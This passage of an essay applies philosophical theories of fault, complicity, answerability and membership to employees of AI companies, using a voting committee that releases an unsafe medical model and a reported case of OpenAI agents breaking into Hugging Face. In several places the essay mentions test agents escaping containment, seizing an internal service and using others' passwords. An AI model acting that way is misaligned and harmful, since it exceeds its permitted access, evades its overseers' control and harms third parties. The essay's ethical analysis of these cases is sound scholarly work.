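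Collins considers the main replies open to defenders of the fault principle. One is that A and C were careless about security. Reviewers in some real cases would be, but in the example the evidence was ambiguous and A and C could not reasonably have gathered more. Another is that the reviewers should have voted strategically. If A had falsely failed the model on security as well, her vote and B's would have stopped the release. But she would have had to guess how B was going to vote, and the company may forbid such voting. A company has good reason to forbid it in a safety review, because people need to be able to trust the recorded results.

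A simpler reply is that the reviewers should have talked. Each believed that the release was a mistake, and A could have told the release manager so without falsifying anything. If she knew how the company would combine the votes and kept quiet, she may be guilty of an omission. To keep all three blameless, we have to suppose that they worked separately, that nobody told them how the votes would be combined, and that the release happened before they could object. Cases in which nobody is at fault are therefore rarer than they appear from the table, though they could still occur in a large company with reviewers in different departments.

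The most promising reply is to blame whoever designed the procedure. Collins agrees that people who direct a group and can change its rules may be at fault for leaving bad rules in place. Whether the designer was at fault here depends on what the alternatives were. Suppose that each reviewer judges each test correctly nine times out of ten, and that their errors are independent. The three procedures below then perform as follows:

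| Procedure | Chance of releasing a model that should pass all three tests | Chance of releasing a model that should fail one |
|---|---|---|
| Majority on each test | 92% | 2.6% |
| Majority vote on the release as a whole | 82% | 1.9% |
| Release only if every reviewer passes it on every test | 39% | 0.05% |

A designer could reasonably choose the first procedure for a model that can do only modest damage, because it lets through far more good models than a rule of unanimity and only slightly more bad ones than a vote on the release as a whole. For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, accepting a 2.6% chance of releasing it by mistake looks reckless, and the designer should have required unanimity despite the delays. So the reply works in some cases, but in others the designer made a sensible choice that turned out badly, or left the company years ago.

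Collins concludes that when an organisation does wrong, often only its leaders have done wrong, and sometimes no current member has. She finds this unsatisfying because members of such organisations feel implicated. A defender of the fault principle need not give this feeling much weight. Lewis observes that people are proud or ashamed of relatives and countrymen without becoming better or worse themselves, and an employee's discomfort may be of the same kind.

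The defender has to decide who made the error. Collins argues that an organisation's act is distinct from the acts of its members. The United States would still have invaded Iraq if different commanders and soldiers had carried out the invasion somewhat differently. Similarly, the release came from the company's procedure, and no reviewer decided on it. Lewis would deny that the company is guilty, since he thinks that a structure cannot bear moral responsibility. If the designer is innocent too, Lewis has to treat the theft of the records as a misfortune, which is strange when everyone who examined the model opposed its release. The defender can more easily accept that the company was at fault and deny that its fault passes to the reviewers.

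### Behaviour that nobody chose

The people in the committee example voted on the model, but AI systems can also do things that nobody considered. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that if a manufacturer cannot, even in principle, predict what a learning machine will do, it cannot be morally responsible or liable for what the machine does. Society must then either stop using such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody is responsible. Krook (2026) extends the argument to AI agents in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, arguing that neither the developer who trained an agent nor the user who instructed it can fully control or predict what it does, and that the agent itself cannot be responsible in law.

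The argument is strongest for behaviour of a kind that nobody had reason to expect. But people can foresee a kind of act without being able to predict the particular one. A man who lets a large, untrained dog run loose in a playground can foresee that it might bite a child, even if he can't say which one. At OpenAI, nobody could have named Hugging Face as the target in May 2026, but a team had already seen agents reaching the internet without permission. After that, people could consider the risk of an unauthorised intrusion somewhere. The fault principle can be applied to such cases by examining who knew about the risk and what they did.

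Some harms will still occur that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener holds that many people are responsible for such harms. He thinks the difficulty is what to do with so many responsible people, and that philosophers have been worrying about the wrong problem. By responsibility he means answerability, an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct to those it harmed. He holds that someone is answerable for a harm, even if she was not at fault, when she caused it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that type.

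Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. If he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would be showing the parents contempt. They may ask him what happened and whether he was driving carefully, and he owes them an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and could not stop. Kiener supports this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that when someone fails to do what she had reason to do, the reason remains, and she should do the next best thing. A parent who couldn't take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The driver can't undo the death, so he should do the next best thing, which includes answering for it.

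Kiener then applies this to self-driving cars. Carol writes software that speeds up a car when the road looks clear, and it sometimes mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that grip poorly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused a crash alone, but together they do. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan must both answer to the victims, as must testers, designers and others who contributed. The size of a person's contribution may affect how strong this obligation is, but not whether it exists. A person can still escape blame by showing due diligence.

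Lewis anticipated part of this. He refuses to define responsibility as a liability to answer, because a person can be liable to many things without being morally at fault. He could agree that the driver should talk to the parents but deny that this makes the driver responsible for the death. This is partly a dispute about a word. But if the parents have a right to an answer, as Kiener thinks, the driver owes them more than ordinary kindness, and a person can be answerable without being at fault. Kiener admits that his argument isn't conclusive, but he explains better than Lewis does why the shrug would be so offensive.

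Even if Kiener is right, his account leaves out many employees. The capability researcher and the safety evaluator plausibly had duties to guard against dangerous advice. The recruiter had no such duty, and it's doubtful that the infrastructure engineer did. An outside contractor who trained the model would have to answer to the patients just as an employee would. Kiener doesn't require fault, but on his account whether someone is answerable still depends on what she did and what her work required of her, not on whether she belongs to the company.

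Defenders of the fault principle can therefore accept Kiener's answerability as an exception and keep their view of blame. For harms that remain nobody's fault, they can recommend that the committee hold a discussion before its votes, take a final vote on the release, or give each reviewer a veto where the stakes are high. After the patients' records are lost, the people who can change the committee's rules know what those rules allow. If they leave the rules unchanged and the same thing happens with a second model, they will be at fault.

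## The view that taking part in the work is complicity

Under the fault principle, an employee is responsible only for her own part in a harm. This is hard to apply when no single part made a difference. So many aircraft took part in the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945 that the city would have burned even if any one of them had stayed behind. Each airman could truthfully claim that his part made no difference, so if that were enough to excuse one of them, it would excuse them all.

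Complicity is responsibility for a wrong that others carry out, based on knowingly contributing to it or taking part in it. In *Complicity* (2000), the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz uses the bombing of Dresden to argue that a person can be complicit without affecting the outcome.

### Taking part without making a difference

Most people assume that someone is accountable for a harm only if she made a difference to whether it happened and had some control over it. Kutz calls these two assumptions the Individual Difference Principle and the Control Principle (Pauer-Studer, 2018, *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*). He thinks the most important harms of modern life come from institutions in which individuals rarely make a difference. If both principles were right, nobody would be accountable for those harms.

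Lawson (2011), in *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing*, illustrates the difficulty with an example in which three people conspire to stab a man to death, and each lands one blow. If it took all three wounds to kill him, each attacker can say that his own blow was not enough. If any one wound would have been fatal, each can say that the man would have died anyway. If any two would have been enough, each can say both. Yet it would be absurd to conclude that nobody murdered him.

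Kutz's solution is the Complicity Principle, which holds a person accountable for what others do when she intentionally takes part in the wrong they do or the harm they cause. She is accountable for the whole of what they do together, in Kutz's words, "independently of the actual difference I make". If the infrastructure engineer knowingly takes part in releasing an unsafe model, it is no defence that somebody else would have replaced the broken machines, though this may matter when she decides whether to resign.

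Taking part in a collective act requires a participatory intention, which is an intention to do one's own part of it. A person's part is the task she ought to perform if the group is to reach its shared goal. Kutz's example is a picnic for which one friend buys the cheese and the other buys the wine. Each friend makes a purchase alone, but the picnic is something they both do. The friend who bought the cheese took part because she bought it for the picnic, even if nobody ate any.

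Other philosophers require more. Michael Bratman thinks that two people share an intention only if each knows about the other's intention and holds her own partly because of it. Kutz requires only that the participants' goals overlap. He worries that a stricter test would excuse people who say they were just doing their job, as well as members of crime syndicates that deliberately tell each member very little.

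Margaret Gilbert objects that Kutz's principle seems to let us blame any one airman for the destruction of a whole city. Tracy Isaacs points out that everyone with a participatory intention meets the same condition, so it is unclear how a leader could be more responsible than a minor helper. Kutz recognises degrees of involvement. In his example of a company that sells land mines to poor countries, the vice-president for sales is at the core of the company's activity, a mid-level engineer is further out, and a shipping clerk is at the edge. Lawson explains the difference by how far each job forces a person to treat the company's goal as her own. The vice-president can't do her job without trying to get people to buy mines, while the clerk only has to see that packages arrive. Lawson considers the amount of work only after the kind of role, so in his view a clerk who works twelve-hour shifts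 is still less responsible than a vice-president who comes in now and then to make decisions.

Land mines hurt people when they work as designed, whereas the medical model hurt people because it went wrong. An engineer can intend to help build and sell a medical model without intending to help skip its safety test. If one manager waived one test without her knowledge, the waiver wasn't part of the project she joined, and Kutz's principle gives little reason to hold her accountable for it. If managers skip the test before every launch and all the staff know, then launching untested models is what the company does, and she takes part in it by keeping the launch on schedule.

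### Contributing from outside

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue that Kutz confuses participating with contributing. For example, someone who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door contributes to the troop's project without joining the troop. On their account, an accomplice doesn't need to intend to take part in a shared act, but her action must causally contribute to the wrong, or at least be capable of contributing.

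Lepora and Goodin set three minimum conditions for complicity. The contribution must be neither involuntary nor accidental, and the contributor must know, or be culpably ignorant, both that she is contributing and that what the others are doing is wrong. In their précis of the book, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), they distinguish an accomplice from a co-principal, who carries out the wrong jointly with others and bears full responsibility for it. They also exclude conduct that has no causal effect on the wrong, such as pardoning something wholly in the past. An employee who dismisses a past scandal at her company therefore didn't contribute to it by doing so, though her reaction may encourage another.

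How much blame an accomplice deserves depends on four factors:

- **How bad the wrong is.** Lepora and Goodin mean the badness of the act, which can differ from the guilt of whoever commits it. If Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman, Jim does the worse thing, but Sam deserves more of the blame because Jim acted under duress.
- **How responsible the accomplice is for contributing.** She must have acted voluntarily, and she must have known that she was contributing and that the act was wrong, or have been able and obliged to find out. If any of these is missing altogether, she bears no blame as an accomplice.
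- **How much she contributed.** The most central contributions are those without which the wrong could not have happened. A back-up sniper is less central, because the killers need him only if the first one misses. It also matters how close her act was to the harm, whether she could have reversed it, and whether she helped to make the plan.
- **How far she shares the wrongdoers' purpose.** Someone who approves of the wrong is worse than someone who goes along with it reluctantly.

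An online summary, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, combines these in a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Nobody could put real numbers into this formula, but it shows which factors can cancel others. An employee with no responsibility gets no blame, however terrible the harm. One who shares none of the wrongdoers' purpose may still deserve a good deal of blame, because the first term doesn't depend on purpose. The second term leaves out badness, so taken literally it implies that approving of a parking offence adds as much blame as approving of a massacre. To avoid this, the score for shared purpose would have to reflect how bad the purpose was.

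In *Causeless complicity* (2007), Kutz argues that an accomplice's help needs only to be the sort of thing that could cause the crime. He is responding to John Gardner, who thinks that accomplices do make a difference, even when they appear not to. In *Complicity* (2017), Bazargan-Forward takes a middle position, arguing that ordinary theories of causation can explain the standard cases of complicity but not all genuine ones.

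Kutz still disagrees with Lepora and Goodin about failed contributions. Suppose an engineer spends a year training a model that the company abandons, while the company releases another team's model without testing it and that model injures people. Kutz would see a reason to hold her accountable, because she took part in the same project with the same intention as that team. On Lepora and Goodin's account, her abandoned model contributed nothing to the injuries. Lawson, defending Kutz, imagines someone who joins a genocide and, despite his best efforts, kills nobody. He certainly seems guilty, but in large part because he wanted the genocide. The engineer wanted nobody hurt, and it seems wrong to blame her for injuries from a model she never worked on.

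### Where a technician's responsibility ends

Skerker's *Individual Responsibility for Collective Action* compares two mechanics. Archer eagerly volunteered for a tribal militia's genocidal campaigns, and the militia assigned him to fix its trucks. Baker maintains four attack helicopters on an aircraft carrier for a country that is fighting an unjust war against one neighbour and keeping the peace in another. Nobody tells him where the helicopters go. On a given day, one attacks enemy troops, one bombs a hospital, one protects villagers from a militia, and one waits for spare parts.

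Skerker thinks that Archer is as responsible for the genocide as the men who do the killing, and that a court could give him the same sentence. Archer joined to bring about the genocide, and if the militia had already had enough mechanics, it might have given him a machete instead. He is responsible for whatever the militia does in line with the purpose that attracted him, including raids he never hears about. But if a fighter rides home on Archer's truck and beats his own son, Archer isn't responsible by this rule, because the beating has nothing to do with that purpose.

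Baker normally answers only for his repairs. The navy is an organisation with permanent roles and changing personnel, and he fixes engines because his superiors order him to. Its size and complexity also keep him from knowing what each repair is for. The militia is what Skerker calls a goal-oriented collective, whose members came together to achieve a particular goal and know what it is. Baker can become as responsible as Archer only if he learns that an action or the whole war is unjust and contributes because he wants it to succeed.

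This condition is too demanding. Suppose Baker finds out that tomorrow's flight will bomb a hospital, hates the idea, and services the helicopter as usual. He doesn't want the bombing to succeed, so he isn't complicit by Skerker's test. Lepora and Goodin would call him complicit because he knows what he is helping to do, and they seem to be right. His reluctance doesn't protect the patients, though it does make him better than a colleague who looks forward to the raid.

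The infrastructure engineer is more like Baker than Archer, because her machines may train the medical model, a translation tool and an experiment that nobody outside the company will use. But she can refuse a task or quit, whereas a sailor has to obey lawful orders. Many people also join a frontier developer because they want to help build very capable AI, so in that respect the company resembles a goal-oriented collective. If building such systems were itself wrong, as some critics believe, these employees would be closer to Archer, although they wouldn't share his hatred.

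### Sharing the company's values

A recruiter contributes hardly anything to the model, but she may influence how people at the company behave. James Dempsey of the University of Warwick makes this argument in *Moral Responsibility, Shared Values, and Corporate Culture* (2015). He defines a corporate culture as the intrinsic values that members of an organisation share and that underpin its goals. By sharing a value, members give one another reasons to act on it. He argues that when those values predictably promote wrongdoing, everyone who took part in the culture has some responsibility for the wrongdoing that results, because they helped to facilitate it.

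Suppose people at an AI company prize speed for its own sake. They applaud teams that launch early and joke about the reviewers who delay them. A manager who waives a safety test there expects his colleagues to be pleased. A recruiter who has never worked on a model, but who joined in the applause, has given him a small part of his reason for waiving it.

The argument covers only wrongs that the shared values promote. If a manager sells patients' records to pay a gambling debt, he isn't acting on the company's emphasis on speed, so colleagues who share that value aren't complicit in the sale. The argument also doesn't apply to an employee who merely works in the same building. Someone who argued for slower launches, and let the manager know that she would think less of him for skipping a test, gave him a reason not to skip it.

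It is harder to decide when a value *predictably* promotes wrongdoing. Ambulance crews also prize speed, so a critic of the company would need to show that speed tends to override safety there, and that the staff could see this. OpenAI employees who worried about monitoring were told that tests had to move as fast as possible. This is some evidence of such a culture, but it doesn't establish how many staff shared it. Dempsey also claims only "a degree" of responsibility, which could be tiny for one person's applause.

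### An engineer, a researcher and an IT worker

Suppose everyone at a company knows that managers have skipped the final safety test before three launches in a row. Managers then release a fourth model without the test, and it gives dangerous medical advice. The wrong is releasing that fourth model untested. The table applies both accounts to three employees. The pre-training engineer works on the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. The interpretability researcher studies what happens inside the model when it produces an answer. The office IT worker sets up laptops and resets passwords.

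| Employee | Kutz: did she intentionally take part? | Lepora and Goodin: did she knowingly contribute, and how much? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training engineer | Yes. Her job is to make the models that the company launches, and she knows how it launches them. She is less accountable than the managers who skip the tests. | Yes. There would be no model without this stage, though it comes months before the release. She has no wish to see the test skipped, which reduces her blame. |
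| Interpretability researcher | Yes, if her work is part of getting models ready to launch. It is doubtful if her job is to find reasons for delay and managers overrule her. | It depends on how the company uses her findings. She contributes if they improve the model or reassure its buyers, and hardly at all if they stay in a drawer. |
| Office IT worker | Barely. She helps the company to function, but her work doesn't require her to think about launches. | Hardly at all. Her help is remote from the release, and she supports every department equally, including the one that runs the tests. |

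The results depend heavily on what the three knew. If the managers had concealed the skipped tests, none of the three would have intended to take part in launching untested models. On Lepora and Goodin's account, they would bear no blame unless they should have found out.

An employee can be implicated in a harm without being to blame all things considered. Lawson thinks the mine company's shipping clerk is almost certainly justified in staying if he has a family to support and few other job options, because such a remote contribution needs only a modest justification. The IT worker could make the same case, but the pre-training engineer would find it harder because her contribution is much larger and she probably has other offers.

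### Employees who mean no harm

Most of these employees would object that they intended to make a useful product, not to hurt anyone. Kutz considers an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that they go into land mines as well as ordinary consumer goods. Kutz thinks that continuing to work with the company that makes the mines is enough to make the engineer complicit, even if he dislikes them. Kutz also describes Miriam, who has pacifist leanings and works in a university laboratory. The Defense Department pays for the research, and the technology will probably end up in weapons. "I only work in the lab", she protests. Kutz thinks that her activities make sense only as part of the department's project, and that she can't psychologically sustain such a narrow description of her job.

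Pauer-Studer objects that some people can comfortably keep up such a description of themselves because they are good at deceiving themselves. She would ask whether Miriam's description of herself is coherent, given the rules and aims of the institution she works for. A basketball player may commit a foul, but he can't reject the rules that define the game and still be a basketball player. Similarly, an employee can't coherently call her work independent of the product if her work is judged by whether it helps the product ship. This test is better because people can't pass it by deceiving themselves.

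Lepora and Goodin have a more direct answer. Someone who writes a cheque knowing that the recipient will use the money to buy weapons and kill people is complicit in the killing, even though she intends only to write the cheque. To be complicit, she must also know that what she contributes to is wrong, or be culpably ignorant of it. A company that sells cars with sound brakes isn't complicit in the fatal crashes it knows some drivers will have, because selling such cars isn't wrong. The objection therefore works for staff whose company has an accident despite taking proper precautions, but not for those who know that the company is skipping its tests.

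Safety staff have a better objection, because many joined to reduce the harm. Lepora and Goodin accept that doing good counts in a person's favour, but deny that good intentions cancel a contribution to wrongdoing. A relief agency may have to give supplies to a warlord so that he lets it feed starving people. Feeding them may be right on balance, but the agency has still helped the warlord, and Lepora and Goodin think it should acknowledge this. They also examine a similar case, the humanitarian organisations that worked in the Rwandan refugee camps in 1994.

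The interpretability researcher should then consider both the harm her work prevents and the harm it makes possible. If she finds a dangerous fault and the company fixes it, she has protected people. If her research mainly gives the company a reputation for caution while its managers go on skipping tests, she may be helping the launches more than she is protecting patients. She can't tell which she is doing from her good intentions, so she needs to find out how the company uses her work.

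Kutz's account is less convincing for safety evaluators. He thinks an employee's will is present in what her colleagues do because they are all pursuing the same end. But a safety evaluator's role in a launch is to stop it if the model is dangerous. If she tells the managers to stop and they go ahead, it is strange to say they are carrying out her will. She still takes part in the company's wider business, and may have to justify that.

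### The comparison with tobacco

In the online argument of 2025, the critic who thought AI employees were worse than tobacco workers also tried to explain why they don't feel that way. He said tobacco has carried a moral stigma for decades, while AI does not yet carry one in proportion to the harm it is likely to do. The Anthropic employee who disagreed with him conceded that a typical job at an AI company has worse expected consequences than one in tobacco, but thought taking the AI job required a smaller failure of character.

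Lepora and Goodin's factors help separate these claims. The critic has a strong case on badness if the risk is real. On his figures, tobacco kills about 80 million people in a decade, and a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive gives the same number of expected deaths. Since no such catastrophe has happened, employees can't yet be complicit in deaths from it, and the wrong would have to be exposing people to the risk. The benefits also matter. One participant said that someone who cared only about people now alive would have a weaker case for slowing AI down, because AI might extend their lives. He called caring only about them an unreasonable way to think about the future, but cigarettes have no comparable benefit even for people now alive.

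A tobacco worker has less claim to ignorance than an AI employee. Ordinary use of cigarettes kills people, and anyone who takes a job at a cigarette company today must know this. AI employees disagree about whether their work is dangerous. The Anthropic employee compared them with people who promoted communism in the late nineteenth century, who were not unusually evil, whatever communism later led to. The comparison is too generous, given what AI companies' chief executives have said about the danger. Still, an honest sceptic who has examined the arguments may not meet Lepora and Goodin's condition of knowledge or culpable ignorance.

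Neither tobacco workers nor AI company employees want anyone to die, so their intentions don't distinguish them. The critic's comparison best fits an AI company employee who believes the catastrophic risk is serious, does nothing to reduce it and stays mainly for the salary. She believes she is helping to expose people to a greater expected harm than smoking causes, and unlike the sceptic, she can't claim to have looked at the evidence and disagreed. The Anthropic employee conceded a similar case, saying that for someone who shared the critic's beliefs, a typical job at an AI company would be a worse moral failure than a job in tobacco.

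## The view that membership itself creates duties

Suppose an outside contractor did the same work on the medical model as an employee and knew just as much. The two are equally guilty under the fault principle, and Lepora and Goodin would judge them equally complicit. If the employee owes anything more because they belong to the company, another theory has to explain why.

Amy Sepinwall makes this complaint about theories of shared responsibility in *Crossing the Fault Line in Corporate Criminal Law*. She thinks Kutz's principle gives the wrong answers for large groups. Nazis and the Germans who resisted them all wanted Germany to flourish, so Kutz would have to hold the resisters accountable for the Holocaust. Kutz could reply that a resister doesn't intend to play a part in genocide, even if he wants Germany to flourish. Her opposite example is harder for him to answer. A nineteenth-century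 American who rejected "manifest destiny" did not share the aim of expansion, but he might still share responsibility, as an American, for the seizure of Native American land.

### Loyalty as a reason to accept blame

Sepinwall's own argument begins with praise. As she tells it, a janitor at Frito-Lay invented the recipe for Flamin' Hot Cheetos and took it to the company's president, and it became the firm's best-selling product line. The president had not thought of the recipe and probably had nothing to do with hiring the janitor, but it seems natural to congratulate the president. Bonuses often work the same way. PepsiCo, which owns Frito-Lay, made its chief executive eligible for a bonus if the company reached its earnings target, whatever he had contributed himself. Sepinwall cites research suggesting that chief executives have only a minor effect on their firms' performance, so she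 doubts that such bonuses are simply payment for results.

She thinks they acknowledge a commitment. The company expects an executive to look after its welfare, sometimes against his own interests, and to see himself as part of something larger. A loyal executive therefore doesn't ask people to judge him apart from his colleagues. If this is why he shares the praise when the company does well, he should also share the blame when it commits a crime, even if he took no part in it and could not have stopped it.

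Executives also help keep the company able to act. Sepinwall accepts that this connects them to its crimes, but denies that it makes them blameworthy. If it did, a film star who lent her name and face to a perfume company would be more to blame for a fraud there than a senior manager who knew equally little about it. In Sepinwall's view, the manager is blameworthy because of the commitment her job demands, and how much blame she deserves depends on the strength of that commitment and the gravity of the crime.

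An executive's commitment creates only a presumption that she bears this blame. She may rebut it if she protested sincerely and strenuously before the company acted. How grave the wrong was and how committed she otherwise remained also matter.

Even if loyalty requires an executive to accept blame, it is not obvious why anyone outside the company should blame him. The patients in hospital never agreed to the company's norms. Sepinwall replies that outsiders have two reasons to want executives to see themselves as bound to accept blame. The first is that executives who expect to share the blame will watch the company more closely. The second is that belonging to a joint enterprise is valuable in itself, so others should respect it by judging executives as members of the company.

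The argument about watching the company shows that blaming executives might be useful, not that they deserve it. As for the value of belonging, the patients gain nothing from the fellowship of the people who hurt them. Sepinwall writes that we blame the executive to honour his commitment, but blame normally supposes that a person should have acted differently, and this executive may have done everything right. Her argument better supports the more modest conclusion that an executive who has spent years speaking for the company should not present himself as a private individual who happened to work there when the patients want an answer.

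### Executives who did not know

American courts already convict some executives without proof that they knew about a crime. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Joseph Dotterweich, who ran a company that had shipped misbranded and adulterated drugs, although there was no evidence that he knew about the shipments. In 1975 it upheld the conviction of John Park, the chief executive of Acme, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees and 874 shops. Park worked in Philadelphia, and rodents had infested a warehouse in Baltimore. He had referred the matter to subordinates and testified that he didn't believe he could have done anything more constructive.

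These cases established the responsible corporate officer doctrine, under which a court may convict an executive who had the authority to prevent a crime, even if he neither took part in it nor knew of it. Sepinwall thinks the best justification for the doctrine is the commitment that comes with the role. She would extend the doctrine to every kind of corporate crime, remove the defense that prevention was impossible, and let courts convict even executives who joined after the crime. But she would keep the penalties mild. For many executives, the conviction itself would be enough. At most, an executive would also give his incentive pay for the period to a fund for the victims and publish a letter of apology.

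The two cases support her less than she suggests. In Park's case, the Court described executives who had both the responsibility and the power to prevent violations, and Park had received a letter about the problem from the Food and Drug Administration. Some legal scholars read the doctrine as a strict form of negligence, which would put the executive at fault for failing to use his power. Either way, the doctrine can't apply to the infrastructure engineer, who had no authority over the release.

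John Hasnas, in *The Real Danger of the Responsibility Surplus*, rejects Sepinwall's extension. He holds that only criminals should receive criminal punishment, and that an executive who took every reasonable precaution is innocent in the ordinary sense. Sepinwall would reply that the executive isn't innocent, because a person can be blameworthy without being at fault. This reply works only if the argument from praise does, which Hasnas also doubts. An executive's commitment may justify giving him a share of the company's gains, and taking it back after a crime, without making him morally praiseworthy or blameworthy. Similarly, feeling proud when my team wins doesn't mean I deserve credit for the win.

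For most of the article, Hasnas accepts Sepinwall's theory of blame for the sake of argument and objects that punishing faultless executives would backfire. If courts punish executives no matter how careful they are, care no longer protects them, and they have more reason to hide crimes than to prevent them. Executives who obey the law on principle may leave, and people who treat legal penalties as a cost of doing business will take their places. The penalties also might not stay as mild as Sepinwall wants. In 2016, an appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two executives convicted under the existing doctrine.

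Hasnas calls this an empirical fact, but he argues from economic theory and gives no figures for how many executives have left. His prediction is plausible when executives risk prison, but less so when they risk losing a bonus. It also concerns punishment by the state, and an executive who faces no such punishment might still owe the patients an apology. But public blame could have a similar effect on AI companies. If people blame every employee for whatever the company does, the most scrupulous engineers will have the strongest reason not to work there.

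### Engineers who hold shares and believe in the mission

Hasnas also asks why Sepinwall stops at executives, since all employees help to keep the company able to act. Sepinwall thinks other employees may rightly treat their jobs purely as a matter of self-interest and leave when it suits them. But she thinks the commitment a job demands depends on the kind of company, its culture and the person's actual duties as well as their title, so a mid-level manager might be committed enough for criminal liability. In her view, an executive who feels more loyalty than the company expects is responsible in proportion to that loyalty.

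If the same test applies to engineers, many at frontier developers would meet it to some degree. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated him. People who see a job as just an exchange of work for money don't often do this. But the letter is imperfect evidence of loyalty, because the crisis also endangered a share sale from which many employees expected to profit.

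Holding shares does not by itself show commitment. A pension fund may own shares in a company without any loyalty to it, and Sepinwall rejects theories that base responsibility on benefits because outsiders can benefit too. Companies often grant shares that employees forfeit if they leave early, which suggests that the companies don't rely on loyalty to keep people. But Sepinwall interprets an executive's bonus as a sign that his fortunes rise and fall with the firm's, and an engineer's shares tie her fortunes to the firm's in the same way. If the bonus helps to show that the executive bears some of the blame, the engineer's shares should help to show that she does too, though she would normally bear much less.

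What she is committed to matters more. Sepinwall compares two executives at WorldCom, the telecommunications company that collapsed after an accounting fraud. Neither took part in the fraud, but one supported the company's aggressive pursuit of profit and the other silently opposed it. It seems right to think worse of the supporter, because he approved of something that was wrong with the company. An engineer, by contrast, might care deeply about making AI safe while her colleague cares only about his salary. If neither had anything to do with the waived test, her devotion doesn't make her more to blame than he is, and she may be angrier about the waiver than anyone else.

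Sepinwall's argument therefore applies to some ordinary engineers, but it gives little support for blaming them. It gives more support for expecting them to be consistent, so an engineer who says "we" about the company when its model wins a prize should still do so when the model puts people in hospital.

### Disavowing what the company did

Collins wants to explain why members of an organisation feel implicated in its wrongs even when they had no influence over them. She argues that members will commit a new wrong if they don't disavow what the organisation did, but she doesn't blame them for the original wrong.

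This depends on how an organisation acts through its members, which it does when they act both within their roles and because of them. A lecturer who sees students outside her office hours because she enjoys it acts within her role, since the university approves of such meetings, but not because of it. A lecturer who strikes over her workload acts because of her role but not within it. When she writes a paper as part of her job, both conditions hold, so the university has published research, even though nobody told her what to write. If she uses the paper to deny a real injustice, the university has done something wrong in one respect, even if it later apologises.

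Collins illustrates the qualification "in one respect" with Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong. Huck acts well, but his belief is still a bad thing about him after he has decided. In the same way, an organisation may have some members who reject its wrong and others who don't. The silence of those who don't counts against the organisation even if its leaders have officially apologised.

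Collins labels the organisation's original wrong W1, the member's failure to disavow it W2, and the organisation's resulting failure W3. After the break-in at Hugging Face, they might be as follows:

| Label | Who does it | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | OpenAI | It tests its agents without containing them properly, and they break into another company |
| W2 | An engineer at OpenAI | She has a chance, as part of her job, to reject what the company did, and lets it pass |
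| W3 | OpenAI | Through her silence, it fails in one respect to reject what it did |

W1 needs some care because nobody ordered the break-in and the agents are not members of the company. The wrong must be something OpenAI did through its staff and procedures. A good candidate is the decision to resume the cyber evaluations on July 7, two days after responders found agents in control of an internal service. If that decision and the others were reasonable on the evidence, the break-in was an accident and the engineer has no wrong to disavow.

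Suppose that resuming the tests was unreasonable, and that the engineer maintains some of the servers used for them. Her team reviews every serious incident. She could write her part of the review as though the only problem had been an outage, or she could write that the company was wrong to resume the tests and that Hugging Face was harmed as a result. At a staff meeting, she could ask what OpenAI will do for the people whose passwords its agents used. If the company invites such comments, she would be acting within her role, and OpenAI would in one respect be disavowing its own conduct.

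Complaining to her husband would not be enough. Collins requires citizens to disavow their state's wrongs publicly, since their private thoughts are not part of their role as citizens. An anonymous leak to a newspaper would probably not be enough either, because it resembles the lecturer's strike. The employee may have excellent reasons for the leak, but OpenAI has not disavowed anything when an employee acts against its rules.

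According to Collins, disavowal isn't meant to prevent the wrong or make up for it, so the engineer can't excuse herself by saying that nothing she writes will undo the break-in. The passage of time doesn't excuse her either. Someone who joined OpenAI in September 2026 could acquire the same duty, even though she was working elsewhere when the break-in happened.

### Exceptions, and the step from states to companies

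Collins allows an exception for members whose roles leave them no discretion. A support worker who must answer from an approved script can't disavow anything as part of the job. But the exception doesn't protect someone who joined or stayed voluntarily, knowing the organisation was likely to do wrong. A support worker who took the job before the break-in and knew nothing of the warnings has a good excuse, but it weakens if she learns the company is still running such tests carelessly and stays anyway.

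A member is also excused if the duty would require too great a sacrifice. Collins doesn't say how much is too much, but members must sacrifice more when the wrong is graver. An engineer who would lose her right to live in the country if the company fired her need not risk as much as a colleague with savings and several job offers. The effort needed to find out about a wrong counts too, as does the number of other organisations whose wrongs a person would have to disavow. Neither would excuse an OpenAI engineer in this case. The break-in was widely reported, and writing a frank paragraph in a review is a small sacrifice unless her managers punish frankness.

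Collins states the argument for organisations in general but applies it in detail only to liberal democratic states. Citizens' role in such states includes voicing their views on how the state should be run. An engineer's job, by contrast, is to keep the machines working, and her employer may want her technical opinion of a storage system but not her ethical one. The argument therefore applies to a company only so far as its rules or customs give staff a say in how it is run. If OpenAI's staff really may criticise the company's decisions through its internal channels for security concerns, they have some of the discretion the argument requires.

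An awkward consequence is that a company could free its staff from the duty by forbidding them to comment. Collins can partly avoid this by denying the exception to employees who knowingly stay. But if the company permits no disavowal at all, those employees cannot perform the duty in their jobs, and the more natural question is whether they should break the rules or leave.

Silence raises a further difficulty. It is easier to see how the university acts when a lecturer writes a paper as part of her job than why it fails to act whenever she leaves something unsaid. At any given time, thousands of OpenAI employees were saying nothing about the break-in, mostly because they were busy with other things. Their silence seems to count as the company's only if speaking was part of their job, and Collins can't assume that it was, because that is what she needs to show.

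The argument is strongest for employees the company has asked to comment. If an engineer signs off on an incident review, anything she leaves out is missing from OpenAI's own account. A recruiter also speaks for the company when a candidate asks her about the break-in, and if she calls it a triumph for the agents' abilities, she helps the company condone it.

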